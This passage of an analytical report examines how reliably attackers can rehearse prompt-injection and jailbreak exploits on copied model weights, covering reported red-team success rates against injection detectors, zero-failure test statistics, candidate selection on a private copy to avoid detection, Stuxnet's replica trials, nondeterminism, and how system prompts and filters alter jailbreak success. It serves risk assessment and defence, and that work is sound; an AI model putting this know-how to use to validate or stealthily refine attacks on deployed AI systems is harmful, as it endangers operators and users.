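The formula overestimates the effect of repeated attempts, most clearly for the two older models. Some attacks or scenarios must have been much more likely to succeed than average, and others must have had almost no chance, as in collection A. For Fable 5.1, however, rounding could account for the whole difference. An attacker gains less from repetition than the average suggests, but may gain more from identifying the easy cases.

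A harder test in the same document shows how much preparation can raise the one-shot rate. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic reports that against Fable 5.1, with the company's injection detectors switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, which is an average *p*, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If the chance had been 2.05% per attempt in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of them.

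Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the detectors, 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% of those on Opus 5 succeeded. With the detectors on, the rates fell to 12.80% and 18.21%, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and all 40 on Opus 5. A best-of-200 score would hardly reflect the detectors' effect on Opus 5, since the attacker broke every scenario with or without them. But the detectors made a single attempt likely to fail when it would otherwise have been likely to succeed.

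The figures for Fable 5.1 also depend on which model answers. When a safety classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker and no detectors, this happened for about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Attacks succeeded far less often in other settings. When the attacker had to work through a computer's graphical interface, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. In a browser test with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, none succeeded with Anthropic's full safeguards on. A program in the test environment checked whether each injection had worked, so noise in a language-model judge did not affect that result.

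Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the card covers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so the rates above describe an earlier version.

Anthropic calls its coding test deliberately generous to the attacker. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection.

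## What testing on a copy can establish

An attacker who runs a copy of the model privately avoids the risk of detection that Anthropic describes. A failed trial uses only computing time, so the attacker can run as many trials as the budget allows and closely estimate *p* on the copy.

An attacker without a copy has to learn on the live system, where every failure carries the detection probability *d*. Checking an exploit that already works well is fairly safe. If *p* is 0.95 and *d* is 1%, an attacker who makes 59 attempts has a 97% chance of staying unnoticed. Finding such an exploit is far riskier. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 candidates that each work half the time, drops each at its first failure, and keeps any that passes ten trials. Almost every candidate will fail a trial, and the chance that none of those failures alerts the operator is about 0.004%. The same search takes about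 2,000 trials, which an attacker with a copy can run without the operator learning anything.

### Successes in a row

A conventional program usually does the same thing every time it gets the same input. *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* (Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) treats tests of such systems as entirely repeatable, so one trial is enough for each set of conditions. Language models need repeated trials because the serving software draws their tokens at random.

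Engineers who test parts for reliability have a standard way to decide how many trials to run. An exploit whose true one-shot success probability is *r* passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability r^n. The tester chooses *n* so that this chance is small, for example 5% if the tester wants 95% confidence. Setting r^n equal to 1 − C, where *C* is the confidence wanted, and solving for *n* gives

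n = ln(1 − C) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the tester rounds *n* up. Jose (2023), who writes about quality control, calls this the success run theorem. To show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the sum is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the exploit must pass 59 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to show | Straight successes at 90% confidence | Straight successes at 95% confidence |
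|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Showing that an exploit's failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. That soon becomes impractical on a live system, but someone with a copy could probably run 2,995 trials in a weekend.

A confidence of 95% means that an exploit below the required reliability would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that an exploit that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement. At 95% confidence, twenty successes out of twenty establish only that reliability is at least 86%, and ten out of ten only that it is at least 74%.

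The rule allows no failures. The documentation for `reliability`, a software package for engineers, warns that a single failure means the test has not reached the desired bound. The attacker with 190 successes in 200 trials therefore needs a different calculation, which gives a range for *p* of about 0.91 to 0.98. A tester can also decide beforehand to allow some failures and run more trials. For example, at most one failure in 93 trials establishes 95% reliability at the same confidence level as 59 straight successes.

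Testers have to make that decision before they start. If an exploit works 90% of the time, an attacker who restarts the count after every failure will get 59 successes in a row after about 5,000 trials on average. That many trials may be easy to run on a private copy, and the attacker may then report the successful run and ignore the hundreds of failures before it.

A test that allows no failures also rejects good exploits. One that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing 59 trials in a row. If the tester instead allows up to four failures in 181 trials, passing shows the same 95% reliability, and the 99% exploit passes 96% of the time. An attacker with a copy can easily run the extra 122 trials.

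In practice, cyber test teams mostly carry on until they run out of money or time, according to Lardieri and colleagues at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. This leaves customers unsure what level of risk the testing has ruled out. Attackers who rehearse until the date of the operation could be equally unsure what their rehearsals have shown.

### Picking a winner from many candidates

The zero-failure rule assumes that the tester chose the exploit before the trials began. Attackers usually try many candidates and keep the best, which makes the selected exploit look more reliable than it is.

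Each of the 1,000 candidates that work half the time has a 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing ten trials in a row, so about one of them will do it. If the attacker looks only at that candidate's perfect record, the rule appears to show a reliability of at least 74%, but the exploit still has only a 50% chance of working on its first real use.

Fresh trials reveal the mistake, because the lucky candidate will fail about five of the next ten. Its chance of passing all ten is again 1 in 1,024. Testers should use the first ten trials only to choose the candidate, and estimate *p* from later trials.

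A perfect test record can overstate an exploit's reliability, by an amount that depends on the other candidates in the pool. The next table assumes that strong candidates work 95% of the time and weak ones 50%.

| Strong candidates among the 1,000 | Strong ones expected to pass ten trials | Weak ones expected to pass | Strong share of those passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 38% |
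| 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 100 | 59.9 | 0.9 | 99% |

Ten straight successes on a copy are good evidence that an exploit is strong if strong exploits are common, but if they are rare, the exploit is probably a weak one that succeeded by chance. Attackers seldom know beforehand how common strong exploits are, and they search hardest when there are few to find.

A longer test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Out of 1,000 candidates that each work 90% of the time, about two will pass 59 trials in a row and appear to be at least 95% reliable. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, the attacker would have to require 194 straight successes from each candidate. Picking one candidate and running 59 new trials on it takes less testing.

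Even fresh trials lose their value if the attacker keeps using them to choose among candidates. Suppose the attacker tests up to 20 candidates, each with a true success rate just under 95%, and moves on to the next whenever one fails. The chance that at least one succeeds in all 59 of its trials is about 63%.

Choosing the exploits that work best on the copy can also favour those that depend on a peculiarity of the copy, such as how it splits an unusual word into tokens. These exploits may fail on a target that lacks the peculiarity. More trials on the same copy will not reveal this, because the peculiarity is present in every trial.

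### Precision and representativeness

Offline testing must establish both how precisely the trials measured the exploit's reliability on the copy and whether the copy represents the target. Running more trials improves the precision but doesn't show whether the copy represents the target.

An exploit that works in 9,500 of 10,000 trials on a copy of a model has a true success rate on that copy within about half a percentage point of 95%. If the operator has put a filter in front of the real model that blocks the exploit every time, the exploit's success rate there is zero. Another 10,000 trials on the copy would make the estimate for the copy more precise, but the exploit would still fail against the real model.

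An attacker's ten attempts on the live system are too few for a precise estimate of reliability, but they test the target itself, including its filters. If all ten succeed, that is evidence of at least 74% reliability on the target, though the estimate may no longer hold if the operator changes the system.

Reliability engineers make the same distinction. Schenkelberg (2015), for example, describes a supplier who runs 22 samples without failure through a test meant to replicate the stresses of shipping. By the zero-failure rule, this shows 90% reliability at 90% confidence. The result applies to real shipments only if the test does replicate those stresses. If the supplier shook the samples but never froze them, the result doesn't show how reliable the product would be in a winter delivery.

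Lardieri and colleagues similarly distinguish test power, which concerns the risk of a wrong verdict, from test coverage, which concerns how many combinations of conditions the testers tried. One of their examples has 256 possible software configurations. Testing all of them is usually too expensive, but 64 well-chosen configurations include every pairing of two settings. An attacker unsure of the target's set-up could use the same method and run an exploit 59 times in each of the 64 configurations, or 3,776 times in total. An exploit that succeeded every time would be much less likely to depend on one favorable configuration.

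But attackers can test only the configurations they have thought of. The target may have a system prompt that no outsider has read, or run on an unknown type of serving software, and so differ from every configuration in the plan.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the chance that the copy matches the target in everything that affects the exploit. Then

R = m × (p on the copy) + (1 − m) × (p on a target that differs)

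Suppose there is a 70% chance that the target matches the copy, and that the exploit works 95% of the time on the copy and 10% of the time on a target that differs. The overall chance of success is then about 70%. If the attacker improves the exploit until it works 99% of the time on the copy, the overall chance rises only to 72%. If the attacker instead keeps the original exploit but learns enough about the target to raise the chance of a match to 90%, the overall chance rises to 87%.

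Offline trials cannot measure *m*, however many are run. The attacker has to estimate it from information about the target, and there is no equivalent of the zero-failure rule for that estimate. A planner told that an exploit is "95% reliable" should therefore ask for two figures and expect the one for *m* to be partly guesswork.

### The Stuxnet trials

The best-known rehearsal of a cyber operation on a replica is the one reported for Stuxnet, malware that targeted the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most public accounts of the rehearsal rely on press reports with unnamed sources.

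The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's. In that report, reprinted by The Hindu as *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), an American nuclear expert attributes the worm's effectiveness to the Israeli trials. American and Israeli officials refused to discuss Dimona. Middlebury's *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry* describes the sabotage effort as "speculated-upon but not officially confirmed".

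A second Times report, from June 2012, described American trials of the worm. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case on the Red Cross's website, reproduces parts of it. According to participants in the programme, officials borrowed centrifuges that Libya had surrendered when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not work out the purpose. The first small trials went surprisingly well, and the worm made centrifuges destroy themselves. At the time of the report, the US government had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

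Stuxnet's code supports the idea of a rehearsal, though not the details of where it took place. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the code alongside what was known of the plant and concluded that the malware was too complex to have any hope of working without thorough tests. He also inferred that the testers needed a cascade, a working group of linked centrifuges, filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. This is an engineer's inference, but it does not depend on the anonymous officials.

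Tests on a replica of that kind could show such things as whether the code could take control of the machines and whether its commands would damage them, but not whether Natanz was still arranged as the testers believed. Langner writes that an early version of Stuxnet was so intricate that any configuration change at the plant could have left it with no effect. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made that version useless.

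Iran also ran the plant differently from a textbook copy. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the centrifuges had a nominal frequency of about 1,064 hertz. An official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told them that Iran often ran the machines at 1,007 hertz, and another official said that Iran kept the speed down so that fewer would break. Replicas tested at the nominal speed would have been under more strain than many of the real centrifuges.

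Other differences between the test copy and the plant at Natanz could have mattered more. Even the IAEA did not know which devices controlled the motors' speed there, and Iran had bought such devices from several suppliers. Stuxnet attacked only if it found enough devices of particular types. That condition may explain why one hall, where Iran disconnected 11 of 18 cascades, had so much more damage than the hall beside it, though Albright and colleagues also consider poorly made centrifuges as a cause. They could not tell whether separate safety systems had saved some of the machines.

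The trials apparently did not predict how the malware would spread, either. The officials in the 2012 report blamed a programming error that let the worm onto an engineer's laptop, from which it reached the internet. Langner disputes this account because an infected controller did not hold the part of the code needed to infect a computer. He thinks contractors carried the worm to their other clients, and that its makers expected some such spread. On either account, the worm spread through people and laptops that a laboratory copy of the centrifuges would not include.

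Besides running trials, Stuxnet's makers gathered intelligence on Natanz to make their replica resemble it. The 2012 report describes a program called a beacon that they developed to map the plant's computers before the attack. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, report from intelligence sources that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. According to Security Affairs' *The role of a secret Dutch mole in the US-Israeli Stuxnet attack*, which summarises their findings, he had to go in several times to collect information that the makers could use to update the code. In the model above, the spying raised *m* and the laboratory trials raised *p*.

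It is unclear how reliable the result was. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to about 10% of the machines broke each year anyway, and output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. The operation also involved repeated attacks. The 2012 report describes small attacks in 2008, no wholesale destruction by January 2009, and new versions after that. Langner, who believes the makers wanted to wear the machines out slowly, says the first version may have achieved nothing. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that states will pay for a faithful replica, but it does little to show that a replica can make the first use succeed.

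Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development budget went on hiding the attack, including the cost of the replica cascade. Physical trials also use up equipment. Each cascade at Natanz held 164 centrifuges, so if every successful trial wrecked a whole cascade, 59 straight successes would destroy 9,676 machines, more than the 8,692 Iran had installed there in November 2009.

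Someone who steals a model's weights can test an exploit on them thousands of times without wearing anything out. The weights are also an exact copy of one part of the target, whereas the Libyan centrifuges reportedly used to test Stuxnet were at best similar to Iran's. But the thief may still need an insider to learn what surrounds the model on a classified network.

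## Whether random sampling undoes offline testing

One objection to counting trials is that if a system gives different answers to the same input, an exploit that worked yesterday on a perfect copy may fail today on the target, so nobody can plan an operation around it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond the same way every time, and that high variance is a problem there even when average performance is acceptable.

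The same researchers showed how far AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) fall short of that standard. They ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, with the temperature set to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. The newest models in the test, from mid-2026, were not reliably more consistent than older ones.

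Some variation in a model's output is deliberate, because the serving software samples tokens at random. Some is a side effect of how computer chips do arithmetic, and it persists after the operator turns random sampling off. Offline trials easily measure the effect of sampling, but they can miss the arithmetic effect entirely.

### Sampling and temperature

Before a model's output becomes a set of probabilities, it is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores with a formula called the softmax:

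P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small *T* widens the gaps between scores, which favours the highest-scoring token, while a large *T* narrows them.

The next table applies the formula to the sentence about the library's opening hours. For simplicity it treats "everything else" as one token.

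| Temperature | "nine" | "ten" | "noon" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 48% | 26% | 14% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The formula has no value at a temperature of exactly zero, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score each time.

Lower temperatures push an exploit towards working always or never. Suppose success depends on a single choice between two tokens, and at a temperature of 1.0 the model picks the attacker's preferred token 80% of the time. The exploit then works 94% of the time at 0.5 and always works at zero. If the model picks that token only 40% of the time at 1.0, the exploit works 31% of the time at 0.5 and never works at zero. An estimate of *p* therefore holds only for the temperature used in the trials.

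The attacker may not know the target's temperature. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a default of 1.0, while the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes 0.7 as the default in most applications. Some developers no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any value a user sets, so its users cannot switch sampling off.

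Temperature strongly affects how well some agents perform but barely affects others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. With a simple set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both 0.2 and zero. The tasks were not exploits, but the results suggest that attackers should run trials at the target's temperature rather than try to predict its effect.

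### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same input should produce the same answer, but Anthropic's documentation warns that it won't always. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in three steps.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 4 to 1,230 three times. The first addition gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the next two also change nothing. If it adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,242, which it rounds to 1,240. He's team added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

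The order of the additions depends on the batch size. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch, because graphics chips work most efficiently on large amounts of data. The software divides the sums among the chip's cores differently for small batches than for large ones.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same message may produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

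He's team ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip and got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against the theory, held by many engineers, that outputs vary because a chip's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The server's output is repeatable if the full set of requests is the same, but each user controls only one of those requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, and the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025).

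The Thinking Machines team sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The team then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the server took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests with the new kernels, up from 26.

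Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. An exploit that needed the model to name his home city would have worked in all 1,000 answers. Answers can differ in wording and still have the same effect, so 80 different texts don't show that an exploit would be unreliable.

### How often the outcome changes

Batching rarely changes any single token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made when it processed each text alone and again in a batch of 32. Only 62 choices (0.19%) changed. In each case the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, so the two tokens had almost the same probability. In the library example, the scores of "nine" and "ten" are 1.25 apart.

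If the 0.19% rate applied independently to every token, a 1,000-token answer would have an 85% chance of containing at least one changed choice. That is consistent with the variety in the Feynman answers.

Attackers care more about whether the changes turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that this seldom happens. An automated scorer flagged 63 answers from three small models as having changed with the batch. Kadadekar read them and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A wider test of 15 small models, which relied on automated scoring alone, found rates between zero and 2.39%. In that test, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

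Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching. With ordinary serving software, 22 changed again, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels. All of this work used small models at temperature zero, and one person checked the disputed answers. The requests included some jailbreak-style prompts, plainly harmful requests, and ordinary test questions. An exploit that barely overcomes a refusal may be closer to the threshold between refusal and compliance than the average request in that mix, and so more sensitive to batching.

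Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, vary much more. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models stored and processed numbers in a common 16-bit format. The table shows standard deviations, which measure how far results typically lie from their average. The last column comes from runs with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which averaged 64 attempts at each problem and compared six combinations.

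| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy at temperature zero | Answer length at temperature zero | Accuracy averaged over 64 sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens | 0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.6 points | 9,349 tokens | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.7 points | 211 tokens | 0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.9 points | 119 tokens | 0.4 points |

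Reasoning models often have to choose between tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% on one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the model wrote a different word and the rest of its reasoning changed. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged in some way between set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, only 2.2% did.

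An early difference in output can decide whether the model succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

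### What offline trials can measure

Even when an AI system samples its outputs randomly, an attacker can estimate how often an exploit works by testing it repeatedly on a copy, as long as the underlying probabilities stay the same. Bombs scatter randomly too, so American munitions tables give planners a probability of destroying the target.

The last column of the table from Yuan and colleagues supports this reply. At temperature zero, the first model's accuracy depended heavily on the set-up, but its average over 64 sampled runs hardly changed between set-ups. Much of the added stability comes from averaging many attempts, which an attacker also does when estimating *p*. With only 16 runs, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points instead of 0.4, so an attacker who runs few trials gets a less stable estimate. Even with many runs, an average over 30 problems can hide larger shifts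 on a single problem, and a planner's one exploit is more like a single problem.

An attacker needs an exploit to succeed, which is not quite the same as behaving consistently. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An exploit that works half the time scores zero, one that works 95% of the time scores 0.81, and one that works only 2% of the time scores 0.92 because it fails almost every time.

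Outcomes on particular tasks are also steadier than averages suggest. With a fuller set of tools and a temperature of 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of its coding tasks per attempt. If every task had had that same chance, the agent would have solved only 0.5% of them on all five attempts. It actually solved 15.5% of them every time and never solved 47%, so about 63% of the tasks had the same outcome on every attempt. If exploits behave similarly, trials on a copy can separate the dependable ones from those that succeed by luck.

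Developers treat an exploit that works only some of the time as a weakness. OpenAI (2026) pays researchers who report ways to hijack its agents through text planted by a third party, provided the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. An attacker with one chance would want a higher success rate but would measure it the same way.

Random sampling limits how reliable a given exploit can be. If an exploit works in 80% of trials on an exact replica running at the target's temperature, its chance of working on the first real use is also 80%. A mismatch between the replica and the target will usually lower that figure. More trials make the estimate more precise but don't raise the success rate, so an attacker who needs a higher one has to find a different exploit.

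Private testing at temperature zero can make an exploit look more reliable than it is. An attacker who runs one request at a time on the same machine will probably get the same answer every time, since no other users are changing the batch. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, running each text alone a second time changed none of the token choices. A thousand successes under these conditions therefore give no more evidence than one. Applying the zero-failure rule to them would wrongly give 99.7% reliability at 95% confidence, because the rule assumes independent trials. Only trials under varied loads would reveal the effect of batching, and the attacker may not know how busy the target will be during the operation.

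### Long tasks multiply the risk

Sampling reduces an exploit's reliability most when the exploit has to steer an agent through many steps. If the steps are independent, the chances of success at each one multiply. An agent with a 98% chance of doing what the attacker wants at each of 20 steps does so at all of them only 67% of the time.

| Chance at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
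| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To succeed 95% of the time over 20 steps, the attacker must succeed about 99.7% of the time at each one. The attacker can test the whole sequence at once, and 59 straight successes would be enough to show 95% reliability. But each step depends on what the agent found in the step before, such as the contents of an inbox, so these trials need a copy of the agent's tools and data, which copied weights don't include.

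The steps may not be equally risky. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on. He changed his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepting Gus Hamilton's analysis of tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Hamilton found that the risk of failure fell as tasks went on, for every model.

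If a hijacked agent's risk of failing at each step fell at the pace Hamilton estimated, a 98% chance of success at the first step would lead to about 89% over 20 steps, compared with 67% if the risk stayed constant. But Hamilton's estimate describes agents doing what their users asked. A hijacked agent might come across a reminder of its real task, or a filter, late in the sequence, which would raise the risk.

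An attacker also cannot safely infer high reliability on long tasks from other results. Hamilton's model and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the longest task agents can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20. A planner who needs 99% reliability would have to test on tasks of the full length.

Random error also makes up a larger share of models' errors when they reason for longer or take more actions, according to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The paper separated the part of models' errors that was the same on every attempt from the part that changed between attempts, generally using at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Combining several answers to the same question reduced the random error, but an attacker who can use an exploit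 only once gets only one answer.

### What remains of the objection

The objection is correct that rehearsal cannot show whether the one real attempt will succeed. Even if testing measures a 67% success rate exactly, about one operation in three will fail. That failure rate would probably have been too high for Nitro Zeus, the plan to disable Iran's air defences on the morning of an attack. A spy service that can try again the next week might accept it.

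The objection is much weaker against exploits that need only one or two favourable choices. Getting a ministry's assistant to forward one document may take a single step, and the ceiling could then be close to 100%. Classifiers like the one that mistook a school bus for an ostrich involve no random draw, so sampling would give little protection to an image-analysis system built the same way. Because of randomness, attackers have a reason to prefer short exploits and planners have a reason to ask how many steps an agent must take before the operation succeeds.

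## How a deployed system differs from its copied weights

Even an exploit that needs only one favourable choice can fail if the target differs from the system the attacker rehearsed on. The argument from stolen weights assumes that the copy behaves like the target. If the target runs the same model, the copied weights match only that part of the system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists the other components that turn a model into a system: pipelines that retrieve documents, adapters that connect tools, templates that structure the input, and guardrails that restrict the output. Serving software runs the model and these components together.

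None of this comes with the weights. A thief who got far enough into a developer's network to take the weights might find some of it there, but the customer often writes the system prompt and stores the documents, usually on a different network.

Attackers can guess some of the missing parts. Where several versions are plausible, they can test the exploit under each and average the results. They can discover other parts only by probing the live system, and every probe risks detection.

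| Part of the target | What an attacker can work out beforehand |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Can often guess it, since a few formats are common, or test each format |
| Serving software | Can sample over the common programs, but not over one the operator has modified |
| System prompt | Can sample over plausible prompts, but needs the live system or a leak for the exact wording |
| Retrieved documents and conversation history | Can sample over similar material, but the real text may not exist until the day |
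| Tools | Can guess them for a commercial product with public documentation, but must discover them on a custom system |
| Filters | Can guess that they exist, but must usually discover on the live system what they block |

### System prompts and other context

A thief who knows nothing about the target's system prompt will probably test the model without one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such tests can be in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared jailbreaks against seven open-weight models with no system prompt, then tried them on the same models under five ordinary system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and none was meant to affect safety. They kept the temperature at zero, so random sampling played no part.

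One jailbreak method's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 2% with no system prompt to 58% with the conscientious personality prompt. Another method's success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Harmful requests sent without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of the prompts, so the personalities alone did not disable the models' safety training.

The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared, which are closer to what a real operator might write. The jailbreak's success rate was 14% without a system prompt and ranged from 4% to 64% with the role prompts, depending on the prompt.

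No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. The conscientious prompt raised one method's success rate against Llama 2 by 56 points, raised another's by four, and left a third's unchanged. An attacker therefore can't assume that a system prompt will affect one exploit the way it affects another. Park and colleagues found that each prompt shifts the model's internal activity along a direction associated with refusal, and that the model's position along that direction strongly predicts whether a jailbreak works. Attackers can measure that position, but only for prompts they have.

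All seven models were small and dated from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Each percentage is the share of requests in a set that succeeded, so it doesn't give *p* for any single exploit. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and method, at least one personality made the jailbreaks more successful than they were without a system prompt. Not knowing the system prompt makes the attacker's estimate less certain, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

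Developers sometimes use the system prompt to correct a model's faults. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems in its newest models by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its public chat site, and was still working on a fix in training. Someone running the same models' weights without that prompt would see faults that users of the site mostly did not.

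The context also includes documents and earlier messages, which attackers are even less likely to know. If a spy service sends a ministry's assistant a document containing an exploit, the assistant may read it alongside forty other documents, after a morning's conversation with an official. The service can rehearse with similar made-up conversations, but it can't copy the real one, which hasn't happened yet.

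### Tools and filters

The same weights can be easy or hard to exploit depending on the tools around them. VentureBeat reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Filters can also change which model answers. Like Fable 5.1, the earlier Claude Fable 5 handed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. A thief with only Fable 5's weights could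 not test how the deployed system handles diverted requests, and an exploit is more likely than an ordinary task to trigger the safeguards.

The article argues that a score measured without the safeguards describes a version of the model that the public can't access. Offline tests on copied weights also measure that version, because they leave out defences such as the detectors that stopped most of the automated attacks on Opus 5.

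### Serving software

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 programs and services that run language models. They tested five widely used programs against a standard reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same. They sent one request at a time to rule out variation from batching. They used five fairly small open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion weights each.

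The next table shows the models' accuracy on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Best serving program | Worst serving program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 16.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 74.3% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.5% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.8% | 91.7% | 0.1 points |

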